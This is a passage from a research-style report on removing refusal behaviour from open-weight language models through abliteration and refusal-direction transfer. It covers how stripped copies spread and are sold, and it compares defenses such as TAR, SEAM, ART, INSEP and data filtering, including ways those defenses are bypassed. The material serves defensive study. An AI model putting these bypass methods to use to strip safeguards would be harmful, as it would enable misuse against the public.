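Young also tested the newer method that the developer recommends, which adjusts the weights until harmful requests produce internal outputs more like those of harmless ones, without using a refusal direction. With this method, the newer release in a pair refused anywhere from 26 points less to 34 points more than the older one. It worked better on the newer models than the direction-based methods did in the Gemma and OLMo pairs and worse in Qwen, though Young ran it only once per model. If attackers adopt methods like this for the models that resist most, an old refusal direction will be of little use to them where, under the cost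 model, it would save the most.

### From one copy to thousands

Only the first person to remove a model's refusals has to search for a direction, because everyone else can download the result. According to the company blog Engenious, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-27B on Friday, August 14, 2026, and an independent uploader published an abliterated version the next day. A version for ordinary computers followed on Sunday, and by Monday people had downloaded Saturday's version 4,285 times.

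Altered copies of GLM-5.3 appeared about as quickly. Vonk reports that they were online within days of the release. Z.ai says it held back the weights for two weeks after the model's launch on August 14, which puts their release at around August 28. A company was selling access to a stripped version by August 31.

These are well-known models that many people wanted to remove refusals from, and people wrote about them partly because it happened so quickly. Their times therefore can't be taken as typical of all releases. A reliable estimate would require listing releases in advance, including those whose refusals nobody removed, and testing each upload, because a model labeled as free of refusals may still refuse requests or be broken.

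Sharing a stripped model spreads its cost across everyone who uses it. If a copy that cost $4,400 to make had 4,285 users, each user's share would be about a dollar. A transfer method that cut the cost by 39%, as in the hardened example, would save each of them about 40 cents, so for most people who use a stripped model, it makes no practical difference how its maker found the direction.

Transfer could still affect whether a first copy appears at all. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, identified at least 1,055 accounts that had published stripped models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. About 400 of them had published more than one. Suppose that each of these 400 has a 1% chance of stripping a new model in its first week, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

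$$1 - 0.99^{400} \approx 98\%.$$

Doubling everyone's chances would raise this only slightly, to 99.97%. If the model is so well defended that each account has only a 0.01% chance, a first copy appears within the week about 4% of the time. A shortcut that made each attempt ten times as likely to succeed would raise this to 33%. Real attempts are not independent, since a good defense might stop everyone for the same reason, and one published trick might let everyone through. But the comparison is consistent with the cost model's result that a shortcut matters mainly for models that are otherwise hard to strip.

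Transfer may also be useful to people who want to keep their work private. A criminal group might not want to draw attention to a model by downloading a copy with its refusals already removed, or it might have a specialized version that nobody else has altered. Such a group has to do all the work of removing refusals itself.

### Counting stripped models

Published counts of models with their safeguards removed range from a few thousand to more than 12,000, largely because they count different things. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in the news site Transformer in November that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July that were labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Uploaders choose these labels themselves. NPR's count from May covered only abliterated models, which NPR reported outnumbered models stripped by other methods. The radio station WYSU (2026) also carried NPR's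 report.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an older study of uncensored models in cybercrime, searched more than 700,000 models and found a higher number of uncensored ones, 11,598. The earliest of these, from 2022, include GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which had only been pretrained and so had no refusals to remove. The study also found that the number of new uncensored models grew from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025.

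10a Labs collected 17,727 candidate entries on Hugging Face, used a language model to classify them, and found that 12,360 involved removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 were original stripped models and 8,164 were compressed copies of stripped models, an average of 2.4 copies for each original.

A compressed copy of a model stores each weight less precisely, so it takes up less memory and runs on cheaper machines. The people who make these copies are mostly not the people who remove refusals. Only 24% of the accounts that removed refusals from models also made compressed copies of them, and three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of the 192 models that one account had stripped of refusals.

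Compression lowers the part of $F$ that each user still has to pay, which transfer cannot do, but its effect is limited. Models of three to eight billion parameters, which run on a good laptop, made up 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found. The weights of GLM-5.3, by contrast, fill 141 files and need data-center hardware.

Making models easier to strip may lead people to publish more stripped models, judging by the history of removal software. Before November 2025, according to 10a Labs, stripping a model required a working knowledge of how language models are built. Then someone released a program that reduced the process to a single command. People published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Slightly more than half of the new ones came from the program.

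Other things changed over the same period, including the number of models worth stripping, so the program may not account for the whole increase. But it went from producing none of the originals in October to 55.5% of them in November. It mainly reduced the skill and effort people needed, not the computing. A transfer method would probably have to come as equally simple software to have a comparable effect, and it would be competing with software that already works on most models.

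More stripped models did not immediately lead to more use. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for applications built on such models. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, but the acceleration began in mid-2025, before the removal program existed. It coincided with the growth of Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with one command. Developers seem to have been held back by the difficulty of running the models rather than by a shortage of them.

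### Hosting rules and takedowns

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker points out, removing a model's refusals does not by itself mean that someone designed it for these purposes. Under the policy, Hugging Face has to decide when a general-purpose model without refusals becomes a tool for attacks.

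Hugging Face's decisions about which models to remove have been hard to predict. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Another version with its refusals removed, from the same uploader, remained available to users who accepted certain conditions. The uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts continued to offer models for offensive use, including one whose makers said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when the publication Transformer asked why it had removed the first model but not the others.

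Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Transformer that determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but that offering stripped models to everyone on a mass scale was different. The cost figures support this distinction, since needing a few thousand dollars and some expertise would stop many people who can manage a free download, but not an organized group.

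Takedowns can restore that barrier only if they reach the copies. 10a Labs argue that removing an original achieves little once others have uploaded compressed copies to separate accounts and services. But by their own figures, three accounts make half of the compressed copies, so a host could affect far more models by enforcing its rules against those accounts than by pursuing a thousand uploaders one by one. One of the three, which had made 936 of the copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models. Copies on other services and private disks would remain, and new accounts could take over the work.

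A free download also carries risks for the person who downloads it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on the site and found five that carried malicious code. People had downloaded these 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them. The largest of the campaigns behind them had advertised its two models as "uncensored" and hidden in them a program that gives an outsider control of the computer. Such models are a tiny share of the total, but they give even someone who pays nothing for removal a reason to check the file.

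### Paid services

Someone without suitable hardware can rent access to a model whose refusals have been removed. At the end of August 2026, a start-up launched such a service using GLM-5.3, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (SUN Media, 2026). The company said it had removed the model's refusals while keeping its ability to reason, write code and act as an agent. It offered the model for offensive cybersecurity work, simulated attacks on a client's own systems and agent testing. It still prohibited text that sexualizes children or encourages self-harm.

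These exclusions show that the seller, like any host, still has some control over how customers use the model. It alone decides whether to restrict anything else. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that US companies were selling dangerous capabilities without oversight. An investor who hosts a podcast on AI warned of a gray market where companies could buy access to models without safeguards.

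10a Labs describes another service that paid an established maker of stripped models to produce one for it. The service charges $0.20 per million input tokens. The $4,400 that the Anthropic team spent on GLM-5.3 would buy 22 billion input tokens on this smaller model. Others then repackaged the model 73 times on Hugging Face, where it is available for free.

A hobbyist may give up on a hardened model if the search costs several thousand dollars, but a company can spread that cost over its subscribers. A defense that only makes the search more expensive may therefore deter volunteers but not a company with enough paying customers. Transfer would increase such a company's profit, but the company might well have paid for the search anyway.

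### Downloads, misuse and legitimate use

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, or about 179 million in total. The tenth most popular model had over 2.5 million, so the top ten made up more than 25 million of the total, and a typical model probably had far fewer than the average. These counts don't measure harm, because one person may download a model many times, automated systems download models without anyone reading their output, and a copy that a criminal downloads once can serve a whole group.

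An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point defines uplift as how far a model's response moves someone towards an outcome they could not otherwise have reached, or not as quickly or reliably. Uplift is a more useful measure than a download count because it requires a comparison with what the same person could have done using a search engine, a textbook or a model that still refuses.

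Applications are better evidence of what people want stripped models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 on GitHub and classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This category covered hacking, fraud, malware and content that specifically takes advantage of missing safeguards. The remaining 75% could serve good or bad purposes. Of all the applications, 37% were chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were programs for processing documents. The classification is based on what the software is for, so it doesn't show how people have used it.

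By October 6, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert took this as an argument against banning open-weight models. It is only weak evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, because attackers rarely say which model they used, victims often cannot tell, and an investigation can take longer than a month.

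There are also good reasons to want a model that does not refuse. A security tester has to write working exploits to show a client that a flaw is real, and a request for one looks much the same whoever sends it. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too. When Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with similar skills, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders without such access may see an open-weight model with its refusals removed as their only option.

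*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Transformer article, reports conflicting views. The developer of a popular removal program claims that most demand comes from legitimate research. Woodward agrees that unrestricted models are effective tools for professionals who investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody can control a model once it is public.

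Arditi, whose work made abliteration possible, told Transformer that he felt torn and would like researchers to look for a middle way between models that their developers control completely and models with almost no limits. Users could then adapt a model without removing all of its safeguards. A security tester, for example, needs help with exploits but not with poisons. Current removal methods are not designed to make such distinctions. Because the directions that Joad and colleagues found for different kinds of refusal overlap, it is unclear whether anyone could remove one kind and leave the rest in place.

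## Defenses that make refusal harder to remove

A refusal direction taken from an older model helps an attacker most when the target's refusals are hard to remove by other means. Whether such targets exist depends on the defenses developers build into the weights before release. TAR and SEAM, two of the best-known defenses, are meant to withstand fine-tuning, while extended-refusal training and abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) are meant to withstand refusal removal. All four start from a model that may already have learned dangerous material, whereas pretraining data filtering keeps that material out.

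### Training against simulated attacks

Ordinary refusal training adjusts a model until it refuses harmful requests in its current state. TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, adjusts it until it still refuses after someone has fine-tuned it to comply. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced the method, which minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

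Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after a fine-tuning attack $a$, drawn at random from a set of attacks. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attacked model prefers a harmful answer to a refusal. The other loss keeps the model useful:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = L_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + \lVert h_\theta - h_{\theta_0} \rVert^2.$$

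$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the error in predicting the next token of harmless text, and the squared term penalizes any difference between the activations $h$ on that text and their values under the starting weights $\theta_0$. The two $\lambda$ values set how much each loss counts.

In each round of training, the developer first simulates an attack by fine-tuning a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples for up to 64 steps. The developer then works out which change to the copy's weights would reduce $L_{\text{TR}}$, and makes that change to the original model instead. This is an approximation, because the attack would shift the weights by a slightly different amount from a different starting point, but it avoids an enormous calculation. Even with this shortcut, Tamirisa and colleagues used eight data-center GPUs to defend an eight-billion-parameter model, and they list the computing needed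 for larger models as a limitation.

TAR worked much better at suppressing knowledge than at protecting refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3 8B to do badly on multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons. Its accuracy averaged 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. For the version meant to protect refusals, the average attack success rate after five fine-tuning attacks was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% without TAR. TAR also lowered that model's score on a test of conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten.

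The protection also depends on which attacks the developer simulates. An early version failed against attackers who fine-tuned on harmless text first and harmful text afterwards. Adding that sequence to the simulations lowered the accuracy these attackers could recover, from 58.7% to 29.7%. Outside evaluators then found that the defense could fail after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning if the attacker's examples came in a different order from those used in training. The original tests had missed this because a software bug made them reuse the training orders. After the bug was fixed, the defense held consistently for 500 steps, but results at 1,000 steps varied.

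### Making harmful fine-tuning backfire

SEAM allows an attacker to fine-tune the model but tries to ensure that doing so ruins it. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, combine three losses:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta\,\cos(g_a, g_b).$$

The unlearning loss $L_{\text{ul}}$ falls as harmful answers become less likely, so an attacker needs more steps to bring them back. The utility loss $L_{\text{up}}$ falls as refusals of harmful requests become more likely, which in practice also keeps the model stable. The last term is meant to make fine-tuning on harmful answers damage harmless ones. The gradient $g_a$ is the direction of weight change that increases the error on harmful answers fastest, and $g_b$ is the same for harmless answers. Fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient, so if $g_a$ and $g_b$ point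 in opposite directions, every step that improves harmful answers makes harmless ones worse.

Suppose a model had only two weights, and the gradient of its error was $g_a$ = (3, 4) on harmful answers and $g_b$ = (−4, −3) on harmless ones. The cosine between these gradients is −24/25, or −0.96. An attacker who moves the weights by −0.01 × (3, 4) reduces the error on harmful answers by about 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, but increases the error on harmless answers by about 0.01 × 24 = 0.24.

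Training the trap directly would require second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for billions of weights, so Wang and colleagues estimate them by comparing gradients at nearby settings of the weights. Training with the trap takes roughly three times as long as training without it. On Llama 2 7B, the defense lowered the average score on four standard tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Under the most intense fine-tuning attacks, that average dropped below 30%, which is close to guessing on some tests.

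Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. They report that no attack in their main comparison compromised the SEAM-defended model. But in a separate test, the attacker fine-tuned on kinds of harm that SEAM's training had left out, and even the mildest attack compromised the model, with harmfulness at 11.7% and ability at 49.7%. SEAM still helped, since the undefended model scored 27.1% for harmfulness under the same attack. They have not tested SEAM on very large models.

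### Refusal removal against TAR and SEAM

Removing a refusal direction takes no steps of fine-tuning, so it differs from every attack that TAR simulates and does not trigger SEAM's trap. Kuo and colleagues tested whether the two defenses help against it anyway. They applied each to Llama 3.1 8B, then either removed refusal directions or supplied the opening words of a compliant reply for the model to continue. The table gives attack success rates:

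| Test set | Model | No attack | Opening supplied | Refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | Ordinary | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | Ordinary | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

SEAM gave slight protection on BeaverTails and almost none on the other two sets. TAR appears to have done much better, but several features of the experiment make its advantage hard to measure.

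The removal figures count the best of 96 variants of the edit for each request, but a shared copy of the model contains only one. The single variant chosen for TAR succeeded on 6% of BeaverTails requests, compared with 5% without any attack, while the one chosen for SEAM succeeded on 58%. On HarmBench, the rates were 40% for TAR and 8% for SEAM. Kuo and colleagues give no single-variant figures for the ordinary model, so it's unclear how much either defense would hinder someone making a single edited copy.

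TAR's HarmBench result is also uncertain, because the paper gives both 33% and 77% for the same search. The TAR model already answered 29% of these requests harmfully before any attack, so removing refusal added either 4 or 48 percentage points. The lower figure would mean TAR almost completely resisted removal on this test set, while the higher figure would mean it largely failed.

Results also varied between model families. Against TAR, removal succeeded on BeaverTails 16% of the time for Llama, 26% for Qwen and 76% for Gemma, using models of one to two billion parameters. The paper reports figures from 23% to 43% in different places for one Llama model of this size with SEAM, so small differences between defenses mean little.

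Both defenses made the model less useful, even for harmless requests. Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.0% to 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. The share of harmless instructions it refused rose from 0.1% to 2.6% with SEAM and 2.4% with TAR. The loss of knowledge may explain part of TAR's apparent resistance, because a less capable model gives fewer answers that a judge would consider harmful.

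This version of TAR may also have been weaker than the original. Kuo and colleagues simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64, to limit refusals of harmless requests, but Tamirisa and colleagues had found that longer simulations gave longer-lasting protection against fine-tuning.

### Putting refusal removal into the training objective

ART applies TAR's basic idea to a different attack. At each training step, the developer estimates refusal directions, makes a temporary copy of the model with the most damaging one removed, and measures how likely the copy is to give harmful answers. The developer then adjusts the original model to make those answers less likely. If $\tilde\theta$ stands for the weights after removal, $y^-$ for a harmful answer and $y^+$ for a refusal, the loss is

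$$L = -\gamma_{\text{ar}}\log\big(\text{CE}(\tilde\theta, y^-) + \varepsilon\big) + \gamma_{\text{ret}}\,\text{CE}(\theta, y^+).$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns an answer a lower probability. Minimizing the loss therefore makes harmful answers unlikely after removal and refusals likely without it. The two $\gamma$ values set the balance between these goals. The logarithm reduces the benefit of making an already unlikely harmful answer even less likely, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm defined.

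Kuo and colleagues added ART to ordinary models and to models that already had SEAM or TAR. These are the success rates of refusal removal on BeaverTails:

| Starting model | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 1B with ART | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 49% | 99% | 65% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 98% | 78% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 83% | 67% |

According to the paper's summary, ART cuts attack success by 10% to 20%. That roughly matches the results for models that already had another defense, where ART lowered attack success by 16 to 21 percentage points. The reduction was much larger on ordinary models, at 44 points for Gemma and 34 for Llama. Models with ART alone also resisted removal better than models with ART on top of SEAM or TAR.

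ART by itself did not protect against fine-tuning, which is the reason to combine it with TAR. A fine-tuning attack succeeded 76.6% of the time on the ordinary Llama model, 76.8% with ART, and 43.0% with both TAR and ART.

The Llama figures come from a separate experiment with a different judge, and the change had a large effect. Removal on the TAR model succeeded 83% of the time in this experiment, compared with 26% in the main results, although both used BeaverTails questions. The figures from each experiment could be used to rank the defenses it tested, but they don't reliably estimate how often an attacker would get a harmful answer.

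ART raised wrongful refusals of harmless instructions from 0% to 11% on Gemma 3 1B, but lowered them from 13.5% to 5% on the version that already had TAR.

### Longer and more varied refusals

Most refusals are short and begin with nearly the same words. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each gave a neutral overview of the topic, then refused and explained the ethical reasons. They fine-tuned three models on these refusals, adding 5,711 ordinary exchanges to preserve the models' usefulness.

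They then estimated new directions on each fine-tuned model and removed the one that reduced refusals most while keeping at least 70% of replies coherent. After removal, the models still refused most harmful questions:

| Model | Refusals with ordinary training | Refusals with extended training | Coherent replies with extended training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
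| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

Extended training alone lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Removing a direction afterwards lowered them by another 4.6 points on Llama and 5.2 on the smaller Qwen, which suggests that refusal had become more entangled with other abilities. An attacker would therefore get a less knowledgeable model that still refused.

These are the best published figures for any of the four defenses, but Abu Shairah and colleagues tested only small models, removed one direction at a time, and did not try fine-tuning. Wollschläger and colleagues found that several directions can control refusal in the same model, so removing more than one might weaken refusal further.

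Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation of why uniform refusals are fragile. When a developer trains a model to begin its reply with a particular word, the gradient at the last layer is

$$g = Wp - w_r,$$

where $w_r$ is the output vector for that word and $Wp$ is the average of all words' vectors, weighted by how likely the model currently thinks each one is. Training moves the activation against this gradient, towards $w_r$. If every refusal begins with "I", every example pushes the activations towards the same vector.

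Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions across which a set of vectors is spread. For the opening words, it equals $1/f_{\max}$, where $f_{\max}$ is the share of refusals that begin with the most common word. It is 1 if all refusals begin with the same word and 16 if they are split equally among 16 words. The stable rank of the model's activations is much smaller, typically between 1 and 3, because other parts of the calculation reduce it.

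To test the idea, Labunets taught a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings. He stopped each training run when the model refused about 60% of the questions, so all versions started from a similar refusal rate. With more openings, the refusal signal spread across more directions, and removing one direction overturned fewer refusals.

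This supports Abu Shairah and colleagues' reasoning, but their method changed the length, content and opening of refusals at once, so it's unclear which change mattered most. Labunets did not test removing several directions and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defense.

### Hiding the difference between harmful and harmless requests

Because a native direction comes from a difference of averages, a defender can also try to make that difference uninformative. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, do this by training the model to reduce

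$$d = \frac{(m_H - m_B)^2}{v_H + v_B}.$$

Here $m_H$ and $m_B$ are the average amounts of the refusal direction in harmful and harmless requests, and $v_H$ and $v_B$ are the variances of those amounts. If the averages are 8 and 2 and the variances are 4 and 5, $d$ is 36/9 = 4. If training brings the averages to 5.5 and 4.5 without changing the variances, $d$ falls to 1/9, or about 0.11, and the two groups overlap almost completely along that direction.

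A model that could no longer recognize harmful requests at all would have no basis for refusing them. Other terms in the training loss therefore require it to keep refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so it must base refusals on something other than the direction. At each step, the researchers train on the requests that are still easiest to separate, because those would be most useful to an attacker.

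Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defenses, including ART, on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the five attacks removed or altered refusal directions, and the fifth supplied the opening of a reply. INSEP had the best average score, which combined resistance to attack with measures of how coherent, direct and useful the replies were. This is a stronger comparison than earlier ones, which often counted gibberish as a successful defense. Brugere and colleagues did not test fine-tuning.

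INSEP seems to contradict a proposal by Kuo and colleagues that a strong defense must keep harmful and harmless requests separated in the model's activations after removal. They found that the requests stayed farther apart in TAR's activations than in SEAM's. Both findings can hold if the model still separates the requests in a way that the difference of averages does not capture.

In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) hides the refusal signal by editing the model's weights instead of training them. The edit replaces the activations that cause refusal with random substitutes, then adjusts the later parts of the model that use those activations so that the model behaves the same. With this defense, refusals after a removal attempt rose by only 2.16 points on Llama 3 8B. They rose by 14.70 points on Gemma 2 9B, but that model also lost more ability.

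### How rankings change with the attack

*TamperBench* is the broadest comparison of defenses against fine-tuning, but its nine attacks do not include refusal removal. Eight are forms of fine-tuning, and the ninth changes activations by optimizing the vectors that represent the prompt. Hossain and colleagues tuned each attack for each of their 21 models, with 40 trials for each pairing, and kept the most harmful result within their 10% limit on lost ability.

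The five models with built-in defenses were all versions of Llama 3 8B. Without a defense, that model reached a StrongREJECT harmfulness score of 0.88 under its worst attack. TAR lowered this by 0.12, more than any other defense. But before any attack, the TAR model answered only about 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that drop occurred because the TAR model ignored the required answer format. When a language model graded the answers by their content, the score rose to 24%, still far below the undefended model's. The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, so it does not include the ability already lost to TAR.

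Another of these defenses, CRL, trains the model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless text apart. After fine-tuning on harmless examples, it reduced harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26, but it made almost no difference when the attacker fine-tuned on harmful examples. It may therefore help a developer worried about customers weakening a model by accident, but not one worried about deliberate misuse.

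Hossain and colleagues also built seven defenses themselves and applied each to three models. With Booster, CRL and two others, average harmfulness after deliberate attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended average on two of the models. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The last two defenses reduced knowledge scores on Llama models from around 40% to below 10%, yet harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70.

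The strength of the attack affected the results more than the choice of defense. When the attacker could take at most 64 steps and only 2% of the examples were harmful, a carefully tuned version of Booster cut harmfulness on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every defense in this comparison. Testing a defense only against weak attacks can therefore show a large improvement that would disappear against a stronger one.

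Defenses rank differently against fine-tuning and refusal removal. TAR usually does best against fine-tuning but greatly reduces the model's abilities, while ART helps against refusal removal but not against fine-tuning. An attacker who has the weights can choose whichever attack works, so a developer has to judge a defense by its worst result rather than its average.

### Why slowing an attacker may have a ceiling

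Some defenses try to slow harmful fine-tuning rather than prevent it. One is spectral deformation, which Rosati and others proposed in 2025 for locking open-weight models. Kuo and colleagues class it among the defenses that make the attacker's optimization problem badly conditioned, meaning that the error changes steeply in some directions and gently in others. A matrix's spectrum describes how strongly it stretches different directions, so changing the spectra of a model's weights can create this imbalance.

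Suppose an attacker wants to bring two weights to zero, and the error is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2).$$

Subtracting the gradient from the weights gets there in one step. Now suppose the developer stores the second weight at a tenth of its value, $u = w_2/10$, and has the model multiply it by ten whenever it runs. The model behaves exactly as before, but in terms of the stored numbers the error is

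$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1^2 + 100u^2).$$

The error is now so steep in $u$ that a full step would overshoot by far. With steps a hundredth of the size, $u$ reaches zero in one step, but $w_1$ shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value.

The delay lasts only while the attacker uses the developer's coordinates. An attacker who notices the factor of ten can multiply $u$ by it, store $w_2$ directly and finish in one step again. Widely used training methods adjust the step size separately for each weight, which would automatically undo much of this delay. A real defense could hide the stretching better by mixing it across many weights, but the attacker can inspect all of them and look for a change of coordinates that removes it.

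Convergence-rate control, the subject of a 2026 paper by largely the same group as spectral deformation, probably offers limited protection. If a defense changes only how fast training converges, and the model can still represent the harmful behavior, an attacker only has to restore the speed, so the defense adds no more than the effort of finding out how to do that.

An attacker's other options also limit what a defense can achieve by slowing fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that no attacker will spend a large fraction of the model's pretraining cost, since that attacker could instead train a model without safeguards. Attackers usually need to spend far less, because they can remove refusal without gradient descent. A defense that makes fine-tuning a thousand times slower may therefore not raise the cost of the cheapest attack.

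A delay may still deter people with little time or skill and give others a few weeks to prepare. But a developer cannot add protection to copies that people have already downloaded, while attackers can keep working on those copies and need to succeed only once.

### Directions from ordinary donors

Defenses that make a refusal direction harder to find in the model itself could make one found on another model more attractive. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They compared the ordinary chat model with two hardened versions. One was trained to behave well when the vectors representing the prompt's words were deliberately disturbed, and the other when activations inside the network were.

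The researchers removed directions from different donors and measured how many of 520 harmful requests each target still refused:

| Target | Its own direction | Ordinary model's direction | Direction from the model hardened on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 20.4% | 20.4% (its own) | 10.8% |
| Hardened on word vectors | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Hardened on activations | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% (its own) |

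On the model hardened on word vectors, the ordinary donor's direction worked better than the native one, leaving 24.0% of refusals instead of 38.1%. An attacker who relied on the native direction would have overestimated how well the defense worked. On the model hardened on activations, the ordinary donor's direction worked less well than the native one but still removed most refusals.

The most effective direction for all three targets came from a hardened model. Abbas and colleagues found that training on disturbed activations had concentrated the refusal signal in fewer dimensions, which may have made the direction easier to estimate accurately. Publishing a hardened model could therefore give attackers a better direction to use on related models that haven't been hardened.

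Directions were unusually easy to transfer between these models because both hardened versions were light modifications of the ordinary one. All three therefore probably used nearly the same coordinates, and the researchers needed no alignment map. Attacking a hardened model from another developer would require translating the direction as well as getting past the defense.

Many hardened models will have a related model without the defense that attackers can download, such as an earlier release or a version from before the defense was added. Labunets found that once OLMo 2 had learned to refuse, its refusal directions stayed closely aligned across successive stages of training, so directions found at an earlier stage might also remove refusals at a later one.

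Whether a borrowed direction works depends on how the defense changed refusal. If the model still refuses using the same direction, and the defense only made that direction harder to estimate, a copy obtained before the defense was applied would bypass it. If the model now refuses by some other means, the old direction should do little. INSEP and Truong's method are both designed to change what the model relies on to refuse, but the tests of native directions cannot show how completely they succeed.

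It is also unclear how the other defenses (TAR, SEAM, ART and extended-refusal training) would fare against a direction from an ordinary donor, because Kuo and colleagues, like Abu Shairah and colleagues, attacked each defended model with directions estimated on that same model. The researchers could test this with little extra work, since they already have an ordinary and a defended version of each model.

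## Defenses that leave dangerous knowledge out

Removing a refusal direction, whether it was found on the same model or an older one, can change whether the model answers, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained language models on web text with the medical content removed, then asked them common health questions. The models had not been trained to refuse these questions, so they answered. One reply described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another listed dry lips as a possible symptom of heart disease.

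Removing refusals from a model that lacks dangerous knowledge would not change the quality of its answers. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, argues that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help anyone if it is deeply ignorant of the subject. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply compliance by accuracy, which leads to the same conclusion because full compliance adds little when accuracy is close to chance.

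A refusal direction therefore can't give the target model knowledge that the model lacks, however well the direction transfers. The donor's own knowledge may matter more, because if an older open-weight model learned the material, an attacker can ask that model instead.

### Filtering step by step

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public account of pretraining data filtering. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text.

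The developer first decides what the model should not know. O'Brien and colleagues chose the background knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology related to biological threats. The questions are harmless in themselves, so the researchers could publish their results.

The next step is to find the documents that teach this knowledge. EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, had over 400 million documents to check, according to its summary, *Deep Ignorance*. Having a language model read them all would have cost too much, so the researchers started with a list of about 6,000 specialist terms. Roughly 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier then judged the rest by their content, since a word like "pathogen" also appears in many harmless texts. The classifier used 0.83%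 as much computing as training the model did.

The researchers tried a strong and a weak filter. The strong filter removed every document that the word list had flagged, without using the classifier. In the final phase of training, which used more specialist text, it removed 9.4% of documents. The weak filter used the classifier in that phase and removed 5.0%. The researchers replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had judged harmless, so the training data still contained about as much science. They also repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

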